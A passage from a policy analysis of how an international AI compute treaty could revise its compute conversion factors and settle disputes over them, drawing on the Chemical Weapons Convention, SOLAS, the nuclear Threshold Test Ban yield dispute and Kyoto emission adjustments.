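The Commission may have left the threshold alone without neglecting its duty. It may have concluded that 10^25 was still suitable, or that rebuttal and designation could deal with the exceptions. It may also have wanted to avoid a fight between governments that sought lighter rules and critics who would see a higher threshold as a concession to industry. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because the Act sets no deadline for a decision and does not require the Commission to publish its reasons for keeping the number. These gaps also make the duty hard to enforce. A challenger would have to show that a change was "necessary", and experts disagree about what the threshold should track.

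The EU can wait to revise its threshold with limited harm. As the largest runs grow, an unchanged threshold covers more models than a law aimed at the frontier needs to, so the regulator and developers do unnecessary work. A cap on effective compute with outdated efficiency factors would instead allow too much compute, and the developers that benefited would have no reason to complain.

A treaty could reduce the problem by stating whether its cap tracks a fixed capability and by requiring officials to publish a decision on the factors at set intervals, with reasons, even if they keep the old values. Officials could still give bad reasons, but states and outside scientists could challenge the stated reasons, and a government that preferred an outdated factor would have to defend it openly.

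## How a revised factor becomes binding, and how fast

After officials settle on a new factor, states must accept it and then apply it to their own developers. Under existing treaties, acceptance alone takes from about a year to most of a decade. If efficiency triples every year, a factor shared by all runs would be about a third of what it should be after even the shorter delay.

### Routes from a proposal to a binding number

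Full amendment is the slowest route. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a majority of all member states must vote for an amendment, with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, has the same rule. Any state can therefore veto a change by voting no, or by voting yes and never ratifying, according to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

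Even milder ratification rules take years. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, can amend its founding convention once two-thirds of its members accept the change. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* shows that changes adopted in November 1993 took effect in November 2002. i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17, 18, 19 and 81* lists another set, from December 2021, as not yet in force.

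Deciding by consensus at a meeting avoids the wait for ratification, but any state can still block the decision. States seem to prefer having this veto. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, examined 491 procedures in environmental treaties and found that most let every member veto a change. Treaties whose members differed greatly in economic power were less likely to have an amendment procedure at all, and those with one tended to protect the veto more strongly. The members of an AI compute treaty would be very unequal in this sense, because a few states have most of the chips and leading developers.

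A qualified majority can bind outvoted states, as with adjustments under the Montreal Protocol. The Protocol's notice periods still add up to about a year.

Under *tacit acceptance*, a technical change binds every state that does not object by a deadline. IMO says it devised the procedure because waiting for a set percentage of states to accept each amendment had caused long delays. The procedure applies to most of the technical annexes of SOLAS, the 1974 convention on safety at sea. States first adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority. According to Jahajee's *How does a convention comes into force*, governments are then normally deemed to have accepted it after two years, unless, for example, more than a third of them object. The amendment takes effect six months later. States can shorten the two years to one, so an amendment takes effect at least eighteen months after adoption. Bélanger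 and Morin count 58 amendments to SOLAS, which is a good record for a safety code, but each amendment is still slow.

Treaties that let states refuse a change can also have different rules for different members. Bélanger and Morin give the example of the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants, which added 20 substances to its original list of 12. China accepted eleven of the additions, India eight and Australia none. A compute treaty would not work with many such differences. If one state accepted a data factor of 2.5 and another kept 2, the example run would be prohibited in the first state but allowed in the second, so the developer could move it there.

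The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty have a simplified route for technical changes that avoids this problem:

1. A state sends its proposal to the director-general, who has 60 days to assess the consequences.
2. The executive council, a smaller body of member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If no state objects in the next 90 days, the recommendation stands.
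4. If any state objects, the full conference of member states decides at its next session.
5. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the director-general announces it, unless states choose another period.

A single objection can delay a change but cannot defeat it, because the conference can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus. Without an objection, the whole process takes up to about 360 days.

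| Route | Who can stop a change | Time from proposal or adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Full amendment | Any state, by voting no or failing to ratify | No limit; nine years in the IMO example, which needed only two-thirds to accept |
| Consensus | Any state at the meeting | Until everyone agrees |
| Qualified majority (Montreal Protocol) | A large enough minority | About a year |
| Tacit acceptance (SOLAS) | For example, more than a third of governments | Normally two and a half years after adoption |
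| Simplified technical change (Chemical Weapons Convention) | More than a third of the states voting at the conference | About a year, or longer after an objection |

States also have to agree on which parts of a treaty are technical. The test-ban treaty allows simplified changes to its lists of monitoring stations but not to its rules for on-site inspections. FAS notes that a state can object to a proposal on the ground that it isn't technical. A developer's government would try this argument against a factor that stopped a large training run. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits such arguments by using the simplified procedure for every change to its lists of chemicals. A compute treaty could do the same for its conversion table and require full amendment for changes to the rules on access to developers' code.

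### The 2019 additions to the chemical weapons schedules

The convention's *schedules* are lists of toxic chemicals and their ingredients that determine which verification rules apply. States first changed them in 2019, although the convention had been in force since 1997.

A Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, and a second exposure nearby in June killed one person. The agent was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals that included it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons' *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the director-general's assessment followed on 14 December and that the council recommended the change on 14 January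 2019, 90 days after the proposal.

Russia proposed its own five families of chemicals on 29 November 2018. According to *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a report for the CWC Coalition, a network of non-governmental groups, many delegations accepted the first four but doubted that the fifth met the criteria for the strictest schedule. The council voted on 25 February 2019 and did not adopt the proposal. On 9 April, Russia objected to the council's decision on the Western proposal, five days before the deadline, and Burundi objected to the decision on the Russian one. Both proposals therefore went to the full conference in November.

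The four proposing states negotiated during the intervening months, and the OPCW's staff took part. Russia dropped the fifth family and submitted a modified proposal on 24 September, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The decision took a few seconds, according to the CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). The director-general notified the member states on 10 December, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

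The new schedule kept both families of chemicals the Western states had proposed and listed some of Russia's chemicals as examples within them. It also added two separate entries from the Russian proposal, as the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) shows. Kimball writes in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia dropped its opposition after the other states accepted Russia's alternative.

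The Western addition took 600 days from proposal to entry into force. If nobody had objected, it could have taken effect in October 2019, about eight months sooner. The possibility of a vote probably helped limit the delay. McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament* describes how the same conference failed to agree on a budget by consensus, so it passed one by 106 votes to 19, with 17 abstentions. Russia had reason to expect it could lose a vote on the chemicals too.

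A change may also take effect at home on a different date from the one on which it binds states internationally. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes came into force for Canada, which had co-sponsored one of the proposals. This was eight months after they came into force generally.

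Even the new list soon proved incomplete. According to SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Stockholm, it did not include the type of Novichok agent used to poison the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020. Using the agent as a weapon was still illegal, because the convention prohibits using any toxic chemical, listed or not, to harm people. In a compute treaty, only the default factor for unlisted techniques could provide similar protection.

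Conversion factors would also be harder to negotiate than the chemicals were. Adding Russia's chemicals didn't weaken the Western entries, so both sides could get most of what they wanted. But a factor is a single number, so if one state proposes 2 and another proposes 3, the obvious compromise is 2.5, whatever the experiments show.

### When national courts do not enforce the new number

A state can accept a factor internationally and still have no law that makes its developers follow it. The D.C. Circuit, a US appeals court, considered this problem for the Montreal Protocol in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006).

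The Protocol's 2005 ban on methyl bromide in developed countries exempted critical uses that the member states agreed on. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses, of which up to 7,659 could come from new production. They also said countries should take existing stocks into account. The EPA then issued a rule allowing the full 7,659 tonnes of new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing the EPA had ignored the conditions on stocks. The record suggested that American stocks were at least as large as the country's entire allowance for 2005.

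The court ruled that the member states' decisions were not "law" under the US Clean Air Act, so a federal court could not enforce them. The Protocol said only that the states would decide on the exemptions later, which the judges called an "agreement to agree". They compared the decisions to a speed limit of 45 miles an hour that members of a treaty on saving fuel agreed on later, which nobody would think had changed American traffic law. Treating such decisions as law would also raise the question of whether Congress may give lawmaking power to an international body, and the court interpreted the statute to avoid that question.

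A compute treaty that said only "the council will decide the factors" could have the same problem. If the US government ignored a new factor, a developer's rivals or a group worried about AI risk might be unable to get a US court to enforce it, and other states would have to rely on diplomacy.

But the ruling was narrow. The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include formal adjustments, and both sides agreed that the decisions in this case were not adjustments. Congress could likewise define the compute treaty by statute to include factors adopted by a specified procedure. That would address the court's statutory objection, though someone could still challenge the law on constitutional grounds.

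The safer method is for a national agency to issue its own rule each time the table changes, but this takes longer. The EPA published its final methyl bromide rule in December 2004, nine months after the international decision. If efficiency triples every year, it would improve by a factor of 2.3 in nine months. A government might avoid most of this delay by making compliance with the current table, including any later revisions, a condition of developers' training permits.

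### How states would vote

Suppose two states are under a cap of 10^25 effective FLOP. Developers in the first state use the two new methods from the example, whose true combined factor is 3. Developers in the second state have more chips and use the reference recipe, so they can train with 10^25 raw FLOP whatever factor the table gives the new methods. The official factor determines how the first state's best model compares with the second state's.

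| Official factor for the new methods | Largest raw run using them | True effective compute of that run | Compared with the second state's largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7×10^24 | 2×10^25 | Twice as much |
| 3 | 3.3×10^24 | 10^25 | The same |
| 6 | 1.7×10^24 | 5×10^24 | Half as much |

A high factor therefore burdens the state that is strong in algorithms, while a low one burdens the state that relies on more chips. Each would vote for the factor that burdens it less, and each could cite respectable experiments because the measured ranges are wide.

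Real states would have more mixed interests. US export controls give Chinese developers a reason to economise on compute, so China might favour low factors for efficient methods. But American companies have excellent methods as well as more chips, so the US position might depend on whose technique was under discussion. A state's position could also change once its own developers learned the technique. Governments, like companies, share a reason to keep the factor low for a method that everyone uses.

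The amendment procedure determines who gains from delay. If an outdated conversion factor stays in force until states agree on a new one, the state with the newest methods benefits from every month of argument. Under the chemical weapons procedure, Russia's objection delayed the other side by eight months. The same delay in revising a shared conversion factor would leave it too low by a further factor of 2 if efficiency tripled every year.

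Some numbers in arms-control treaties were negotiated rather than measured. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. If each bomber carried 16 weapons, a fleet of 50 would count as 50 warheads but could deliver 800. The rule was easy to apply, and both sides could accept it because they knew roughly what the other's bombers could do.

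States could similarly negotiate a conversion factor, for example by setting every data technique at 2. Inspectors would have less to argue about. The risk, as with an outdated factor, is that developers would turn to the techniques it understated most. A negotiated factor is safer if it is labeled as such in the treaty, so that nobody later mistakes it for evidence of how capable a model will be.

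### The arithmetic of delay

If efficiency grows g-fold a year, and T years pass between the evidence for a factor and the day the factor takes effect, the official number is too low by

g^T

| Yearly growth in efficiency (g) | 30 days | 90 days | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 1.16 | 1.56 | 6 | 36 |
| 60 | 1.40 | 2.74 | 60 | 3,600 |

The three rates span the published estimates. The highest is a catch-up rate and is unlikely to hold for two years, but the error would be large even at the other two. If a revision took 600 days, as the chemical weapons change did, the correct factor would by then be 6 times the shared one at the lowest rate and 19 times at the middle rate.

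Without a revision to the shared factor, the example run's 11% margin would last 35 days if efficiency tripled each year, about three weeks if it grew sixfold each year, and nine days if it grew sixtyfold.

Regular revisions still leave some error, because the evidence becomes outdated both while officials process it and while the resulting factor is in force. If processing takes L years and revisions come every P years, the error rises from g^L just after a revision to g^(L+P) just before the next. With half a year of processing, annual revisions and threefold annual growth (g = 3), the factor would always be too low, by 1.7 to 5.2 times. Officials could instead set the factor they expect to be right at the end of the period, but developers would then face a factor three times too high at the start.

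The formula applies to a single factor shared by all runs, or to a raw cap that officials lower to keep up with better methods. Factors in an itemised table go out of date more slowly, so a delay in revising the table mostly affects techniques it doesn't list yet.

A regime that also restricted research might lower g. At 1.2-fold annual growth, a two-year delay would cause only a 1.44-fold error, and the slower treaty procedures would become tolerable. Barnett argues that governments would probably need some such restrictions to hold AI progress back for more than a few months. He adds that the restrictions might fail because researchers could move to uncooperative states, governments could hide research in classified programmes, and AI systems that automated research would make limits on human researchers much less useful. Drafters should therefore not assume a low g when they set the treaty's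 procedures, although the parties could relax them later if measurements showed that progress had slowed.

Errors from delay are also hard to undo. Raising the factor after somebody has trained a dangerous model would stop the next run but would not remove the first model, and Barnett thinks it may be impossible to prove to other states that every copy of such a model has been deleted.

### Automatic increases and triggers

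A treaty could raise the shared factor on a schedule, without waiting for a vote. Raising it 9.6% a month, for example, would triple it in a year. If the schedule multiplies the factor by a each year and true efficiency grows by a multiple of g, the official factor will be off by a factor of (g/a)^T after T years. With a schedule of 3 and true growth of 6, it would be too low by a factor of 4 after two years, compared with 36 if it were not updated at all.

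The schedule can also overshoot. If research restrictions held growth to 1.2-fold a year, a schedule of threefold a year would make the factor 6.25 times too high after two years, and developers would lose most of the compute the cap was meant to allow them. A cautious treaty might allow that for a while, but states whose companies were losing money would probably not accept it.

A scheduled increase in the factor may be more valuable for its political effect than for its accuracy. A state that benefits from an old, fixed factor only has to prevent agreement on a new one. If the factor rises by default, that state has to persuade the council to slow the increase. Its developers have the best evidence of how fast methods are improving, and they would then have a reason to share it. States would also have ratified the schedule as part of the treaty, so it should avoid most of the trouble that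 US courts had with decisions made after ratification.

The main burden falls on developers with old methods, as it does with any factor applied to every run. Under a threefold schedule, a run of 6×10^24 raw FLOP with the reference recipe would go from under the cap to over it in less than six months, even though the model would be no more capable than before. The treaty could exempt developers that prove they use only a listed older recipe, but this would require more inspections.

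A *trigger* changes the factor when something observable happens, as in the proposal by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues for adjusting compute limits. For a shared factor, the rule might raise the number whenever two independent laboratories find that a complete recipe has at least 1.5 times the efficiency listed in the table. The rule would then apply about every four and a half months if efficiency grew threefold a year, and about every two years if it grew 1.2-fold a year, so nobody would have to predict the rate.

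States could agree on such a rule before they knew whose methods it would affect. But somebody still has to run the tests, and a noisy result could wrongly raise the factor, which is why the rule needs two laboratories. Developers might also hide their best methods to avoid triggering an increase. A trigger works best as a supplement to scheduled increases, which continue whether or not developers publish anything.

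### Emergency changes

The draft treaties' thirty-day emergency power would let a director-general act within the period in the first column of the delay table. But even an unopposed change under the chemical weapons procedure takes up to 360 days, so the emergency factor could lapse up to eleven months before the permanent one took effect.

A provisional factor could fill this gap. To stop a director-general from overusing them, the treaty could let the council cancel any provisional factor at any time by a two-thirds vote, and require the staff to publish their evidence within thirty days. It would make sense to allow provisional factors only for increases, because a mistaken increase loses a developer some months of training, whereas a mistaken decrease could let through a model that nobody can withdraw.

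### Runs already under way

Training takes months, so some runs will always be in progress when a factor changes. Shipping regulators face a similar problem with ships already at sea. IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026* describes a requirement for electronic inclinometers, which measure how far a ship is leaning, on certain large cargo ships built on or after that date. A compute treaty could likewise apply each new factor only to runs that start after it takes effect.

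The alternatives are to apply the new factor to the rest of the run, or to all of it. If the example run is half finished when its combined factor rises from 3 to 4, the three rules give these results:

| Rule | Raw compute the developer may use, out of a planned 3×10^24 | Effective compute at the new factor |
|---|---|---|
| Old factor until the run ends | 3×10^24 | 1.2×10^25 |
| New factor for the remaining operations | 2.9×10^24 | 1.15×10^25 |
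| New factor for the whole run | 2.5×10^24 | 10^25 |

The middle rule achieves little, though it looks fair. The factor describes how efficient the recipe is, and the recipe was equally efficient in both halves of the run. Only the last rule keeps the model within the cap, and it requires the developer to give up a sixth of its planned compute.

Keeping the old factor for runs already under way gives developers certainty, but it also gives them a reason to start runs early. With the chemical weapons treaty's 180-day notice period, a developer could learn of an increase, begin a new run and finish it before the increase took effect. It could also start a small run as a placeholder and keep extending it. An AI treaty could limit both practices by shortening the notice period to a few weeks and by applying the old factor only to the code, raw compute and end date that the developer declared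 before the announcement. If efficiency grew threefold a year and this protection lasted at most six months, it would add an error of no more than a factor of about 1.7.

For routine increases, that drawback is probably acceptable when a run is well below the cap. Runs near the cap should have to follow the new factor throughout, and so should any run affected by an emergency increase. A developer could prepare by planning its run with some compute to spare.

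A run may already be over the cap under the new factor. If the example's combined factor were 8, the half-finished run would be at 1.2×10^25 effective FLOP. The developer would have to stop at once, and the treaty would need a rule for the partly trained model. For example, inspectors could keep it sealed until the council decided whether the developer must destroy it.

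## How disputes over a contested factor could be settled

A developer that has to stop a half-finished run will probably contest the factor behind the order. Another state might complain that a factor is too low and lets a rival train a model above the cap. In the running example, the run is legal if the data technique's factor is 2 and illegal if it is 3. A dispute over that factor can be about the experiments behind it, how officials used them, or what the developer is actually doing.

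### What the parties disagree about

Suppose the official factor is 2 and another state objects. It may think the laboratory measured badly, for example by tuning the new recipe less carefully than the reference recipe. It may accept the measurements but object to how the council picked a single value from them. Or it may accept the table but suspect that the developer is using a newer, better data filter than the one listed.

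| Question | Who might raise it | Evidence | Suitable forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the measurement right? | The developer, another state or the treaty's own scientists | Repeated experiments and the full record of earlier ones | Joint technical commission, or independent experts |
| Did officials choose the value properly? | Any state | The measured range, the council's reasons and its voting record | Council, then a court if the council broke its own rules |
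| Did the run use the technique? | The secretariat, or a state with intelligence about the run | Code, data, chip logs, interviews and tests of the model | Inspectors for the facts, council for the penalty |

In a *joint technical commission*, scientists from the states in dispute run the tests together. Each government can trust what its own people saw, but the two sides may never agree. In an *independent expert determination*, the parties put a narrow technical question to outside specialists and promise in advance to accept the answer. This guarantees a result if the parties can find competent, neutral specialists. A treaty could combine the two by having a commission run the experiments and letting outside experts decide if it deadlocks.

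A court is poorly placed to choose between a conversion factor of 2 and one of 3, but it can check whether the council stayed within the measured range and gave its reasons. If the council failed to do either, the court can send the decision back without picking a number itself.

The treaty should also state that a developer that keeps to the official factor has not broken the rules, even if the factor later proves too low. Otherwise, raising a factor would amount to accusing developers that had relied on the old one of a violation.

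### The dispute article in a draft treaty

Article XI of the If Anyone Builds It draft covers suspected violations and "ambiguous situations", so a state could use it to contest a factor. The complaining state notifies the other state, the director-general and the executive council. The other state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If that does not resolve the matter, the complaining state can ask the council for help or request a challenge inspection. The council can have the secretariat compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a settlement.

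If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Those include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI hardware. These remedies make sense for a secret attempt to build superintelligence but are far out of proportion to an honest disagreement over a data filter, which is another reason to keep disputes about measurement separate from disputes about compliance.

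According to the commentary in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the article borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state up to ten days to answer a request for clarification. The drafters cut this to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they thought even that might be too long. The convention's executive council can offer to mediate, call on the states to start a settlement process of their choice, and recommend a time limit. It also encourages states to take suitable cases to the International Court of Justice. In serious cases, the council brings the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

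Five days is enough for a government to explain which filter a developer used, but not to measure the filter's factor, because even the basic set of tests described earlier would take about eight days on 1,000 chips. The draft article sets no deadline once the complaint reaches the council. The members would then decide a technical question by majority vote, and some would vote with their allies.

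Deadlock is more likely under the agreement by Scher and colleagues. Both the United States and China must consent even to a challenge inspection, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so either country could block a ruling against its own developers. The International Court of Justice could avoid a deadlock, but its cases often take years, and its judges would still need outside experts to interpret the experiments.

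Only states can bring complaints under Article XI. A developer that thinks its factor is too high would have to persuade its government to bring one, and a government with several developers might not want to use its political influence on behalf of just one. Giving developers direct access to the experts would be fairer, at least for disputes about measurement.

### The seismic yield dispute

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade about a conversion much like an AI conversion factor. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 limited underground nuclear weapon tests to a *yield*, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons. American experts could not measure Soviet yields directly, so they recorded the seismic waves from each explosion, calculated a magnitude and converted it into a yield.

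The conversion formula came mainly from American tests in Nevada. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains that hot rock deep under the Nevada site absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the colder rock under the main Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan transmits it well. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger than an American one of the same yield. Analysts had to subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitude, and they disagreed about how large it should be.

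Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a formula for large explosions in Nevada. With a correction b for the difference in geology, it becomes

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × (magnitude − b) − 4.95

Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so a small change in b has a large effect on the yield. The largest Soviet explosions after the treaty had magnitudes of about 6.2, for which the formula gives these yields:

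| Correction (b) | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| 0 | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

Studies from the early 1970s, some from within the US Defense Department, had already shown that a correction was needed. According to Evernden and Marsh, the government rejected this finding until 1977 and then adopted a correction of 0.2, although it had evidence for at least 0.40 at the Kazakh site. Jack Evernden had helped discover the effect, so he was not neutral. But the Office of Technology Assessment also reports that panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended larger corrections and the government raised its figure several times.

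Critics on the other side thought that any correction was a political favour. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration introduced the correction in 1977 to avoid confronting the Soviet Union, and that it turned apparent yields of around 300 kilotons into compliant ones. Both sides accused the government of choosing the number for political reasons, and outsiders could not easily judge these accusations because the constants in the official formula were secret.

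In July 1986, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had concluded that earlier estimates of Soviet test yields were too high and had adopted a method that produced lower ones (Gordon 1986). The Reagan administration still told Congress in March 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

The evidence that Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit was weak. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, random error will put about half of the estimates above the limit. Statistical studies of the whole Soviet programme found a pattern consistent with compliance.

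Even experts who saw no cheating disagreed about the correction. Evernden and Marsh preferred 0.45 for the Kazakh site. That still put the largest explosions there at about 175 kilotons, and they expected seismological details to explain the excess. A group led by the seismologist Lynn Sykes used 0.35 with its own magnitude data and estimated the six largest at 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging about 153.

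The treaty's original protocol offered a partial remedy by requiring both countries to exchange geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from each geologically distinct testing area. But the protocol would apply only after ratification, and the US Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately, so the dispute blocked the exchange of data that could have helped resolve it. Many experts also doubted that yields reported by the Soviet Union would be useful without independent checks.

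The two governments eventually agreed to take measurements at each other's test sites, and did so in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. The plan was to record each explosion seismically and measure its yield separately with a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. Comparing the two measurements shows how large a seismic signal a known yield produces at that site, so analysts no longer have to infer the correction from geology.

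Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. They provided for on-site inspections of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017)) and direct yield measurements above 50 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment with leading to ratification on 11 December 1990. The National Academies conclude that cooperation under the treaty produced a shared understanding of how magnitude relates to yield at the two sites.

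Better relations between the governments surely helped too, since neither would have let the other's scientists onto its test site in the worst years of the Cold War. The CIA had also lowered its estimates before the experiment. But joint measurement gave both governments data that neither had to accept on trust. The offer itself was also informative because, as the Office of Technology Assessment notes, calibrating the site would improve estimates of past explosions, so a country that had been cheating there would have had good reason to refuse.

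The most useful lesson for an AI treaty may be that the duty to take part in joint tests should apply from the day the treaty takes effect, before anyone contests a factor. The treaty could also allow for small errors in declared compute, so that the council would not have to treat each one as a violation. The two countries had agreed to a similar allowance, tolerating one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because weapon designers cannot predict yields exactly.

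### Conservative estimates under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions, had a procedure for supplying an agreed number to use during a dispute, which the test-ban treaty lacked. According to a draft decision in UNFCCC (2001), a UN climate convention document, the Protocol's members recognised that they needed confidence in each country's emission estimates to judge compliance.

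The procedure applied when a country's estimate was incomplete or did not follow the agreed methods:

1. Expert reviewers told the country about the deficiency and gave it a chance to correct the figure.
2. If the problem remained, they calculated a replacement, called an *adjustment*.
3. The country could accept the adjustment or contest it before the treaty's compliance committee.

Under the UNFCCC decision on adjustments, the figure that replaced a country's own estimate had to be "conservative", so as not to understate emissions. Suppose a country reported 80,000 tonnes of methane from leaking pipelines but had no good measurements, and experts thought the true amount could be anywhere from 70,000 to 120,000 tonnes. The reviewers would choose a figure towards the upper end. The country would then have a reason to measure its leaks properly, because better data would bring the figure down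 if its emissions really were lower.

Review teams can differ on how cautious an estimate should be. A draft decision in UNFCCC (2005) therefore asked the lead reviewers to recommend ways to apply the guidance more consistently, especially when making estimates conservative. An AI treaty could reduce this inconsistency by specifying the rule, such as using the top of the 95% range.

The process could be slow. Draft rules in UNFCCC (2012) gave reviewers up to twelve months to complete a country's initial review, including any adjustments. Under another UNFCCC decision, the secretariat could start publishing a country's annual accounts only after the initial review was complete and any questions about adjustments were resolved. A delay that long matters less for emissions than for a compute cap, because a country that emitted too much can make up for it later, while a dispute affecting a compute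 cap has to be settled before training ends.

### A data factor of 2 or 3

A cautious provisional factor works well alongside a joint experiment because it controls the risk while scientists run the tests. In the example, the developer says the data technique's factor is 2, and another state says it is 3. Since the architecture factor is 1.5, the run fits under the cap only if the data factor is at most 2.22.

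Each provisional value would allow a different maximum run, and each could be wrong:

| Provisional data factor | Largest raw run allowed | Effective compute if the true factor is 2 | Effective compute if the true factor is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3×10^24 | 10^25 | 1.5×10^25 |
| 3 | 2.2×10^24 | 6.7×10^24 | 10^25 |

If the provisional factor is 2 and the correct factor is 3, a developer can exceed the cap by half. If the provisional factor is 3 and the correct factor is 2, the developer loses a third of the compute the cap was meant to allow. The Kyoto approach would set the provisional factor at 3.

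The joint commission would train the reference recipe with and without the data technique, at sizes both states had agreed on in advance. The basic tests go up to 10^23 FLOP. Adding three runs of each version at 3×10^23 FLOP would make the largest test a tenth the size of the disputed run. The whole set would take 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 29 days and use about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, more than four-fifths as much as the disputed run. A regime could do this for an important technique, but not for every complaint.

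The developer could start its run before the results were ready and continue to 2.2×10^24 raw FLOP, which is legal under either factor. With 1,000 H100s of its own, it would reach that point after about 26 days and have to pause for about three days until the commission finished. A developer with more chips would have to pause for longer, unless the commission also had more. If the commission found a factor of at most 2.22, the run could continue to its planned end. If it found 3, the developer would have to stop, and its model would be somewhat worse than if it had planned a shorter run, because developers usually adjust the training settings towards the end.

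This schedule assumes that the commission can begin at once. The treaty would therefore need chips that the commission could use at short notice and a standing list of scientists whom both states had approved, like the lists of inspectors in the If Anyone Builds It draft.

The states should also agree on which question they want answered. If they only want to know whether this run may proceed, the commission can compare the reference recipe with the developer's complete recipe and check whether the combined factor exceeds 3.33. This avoids multiplying two separately measured factors, but it would not give other developers a table entry for the data technique.

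### Who has to prove what

After the tests, the evidence may still be unclear, and the treaty needs a rule for that case. Let p be the probability that the run would exceed the cap, H the harm from wrongly allowing it and B the cost of wrongly blocking it. Allowing the run is better when

p × H < (1 − p) × B

which is the same as

p < B / (B + H)

If wrongly allowing the run would be nine times as bad as wrongly blocking it, the developer would have to show with at least 90% confidence that the run was under the cap. If the two errors were equally bad, the developer would only have to show that the run was more likely than not under the cap.

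The ratio of H to B depends partly on where states set the cap. If they set it well below the level they consider dangerous, a run that exceeds the cap by a third may do no harm, and a 90% standard would be excessive. If they set the cap close to that level, 90% may be too low. As with the choice of test, the council should settle the standard before any dispute arises.

The developer has most of the evidence, which is another reason to give it the burden of proof. EU law does this when a developer argues that its model poses no systemic risk. But if a complaint alone could trigger the cautious factor, a state could hold back a rival's runs by filing repeated complaints.

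A fairer rule would divide the burden of proof. The complaining state would first have to present an experiment or other specific evidence that the official factor was too low. Independent experts could decide within a few days whether the evidence was serious enough. If it was, the higher provisional factor would apply and the developer would have to justify the lower one. For an unlisted technique, the high default already applies, so the developer would bear the burden of proof from the start.

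The provisional factor should also have a time limit. If the tests run late because the complaining state withholds chips or scientists, the old factor should return, but if the developer causes the delay by refusing access, the higher provisional factor should stay. The treaty could make the complaining state pay for the tests if its claim fails, although a rich government might consider this a cheap way to slow a competitor.

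### Testing a secret technique

The developer may accept a higher factor to avoid showing its data filter to a rival's scientists. The Kyoto rules allow a similar choice, since a country that does not supply adequate data receives a conservative estimate. This may be the simplest solution for a small run, but a developer with a run near the cap would lose a third of its compute by keeping the filter secret. It would therefore want a way to prove its case without revealing the method.

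To test a data-filtering technique, the commission may not need the filter itself. It can train on filtered text from the developer and compare the result with that of training on the reference data. To prevent the developer from supplying unusually poor text, the commission should draw its own random sample from the data for the planned run. It can also record a digital fingerprint of the full dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and inspectors can check it when training starts. The text would still reveal something about the filter, so the commission should run the tests on isolated machines, and the scientists should take away only the performance curves.

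A new architecture is harder to hide, because someone has to run it. As on an expert panel, a few members acceptable to both sides could inspect the code for the rest, here at the developer's site. Kyoto's reviewers faced a similar problem, and in a UNFCCC decision, member states asked their scientific advisers how reviewers could use confidential data while away from both the country under review and the secretariat's office. For training code, the safest answer is probably not to allow this, so members would have to travel.

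Nuclear testing also involved a trade-off between accuracy and secrecy. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, chemical analysis of an explosion's nuclear by-products could determine the yield to within about 10%, but might reveal the weapon's design. CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 and revealed less, but it required foreign personnel at the site. The New York Times reported that American experts disagreed strongly about relying on it. Seismic measurement could be about as accurate as CORRTEX once the site had been calibrated, and it did not require foreign personnel there.

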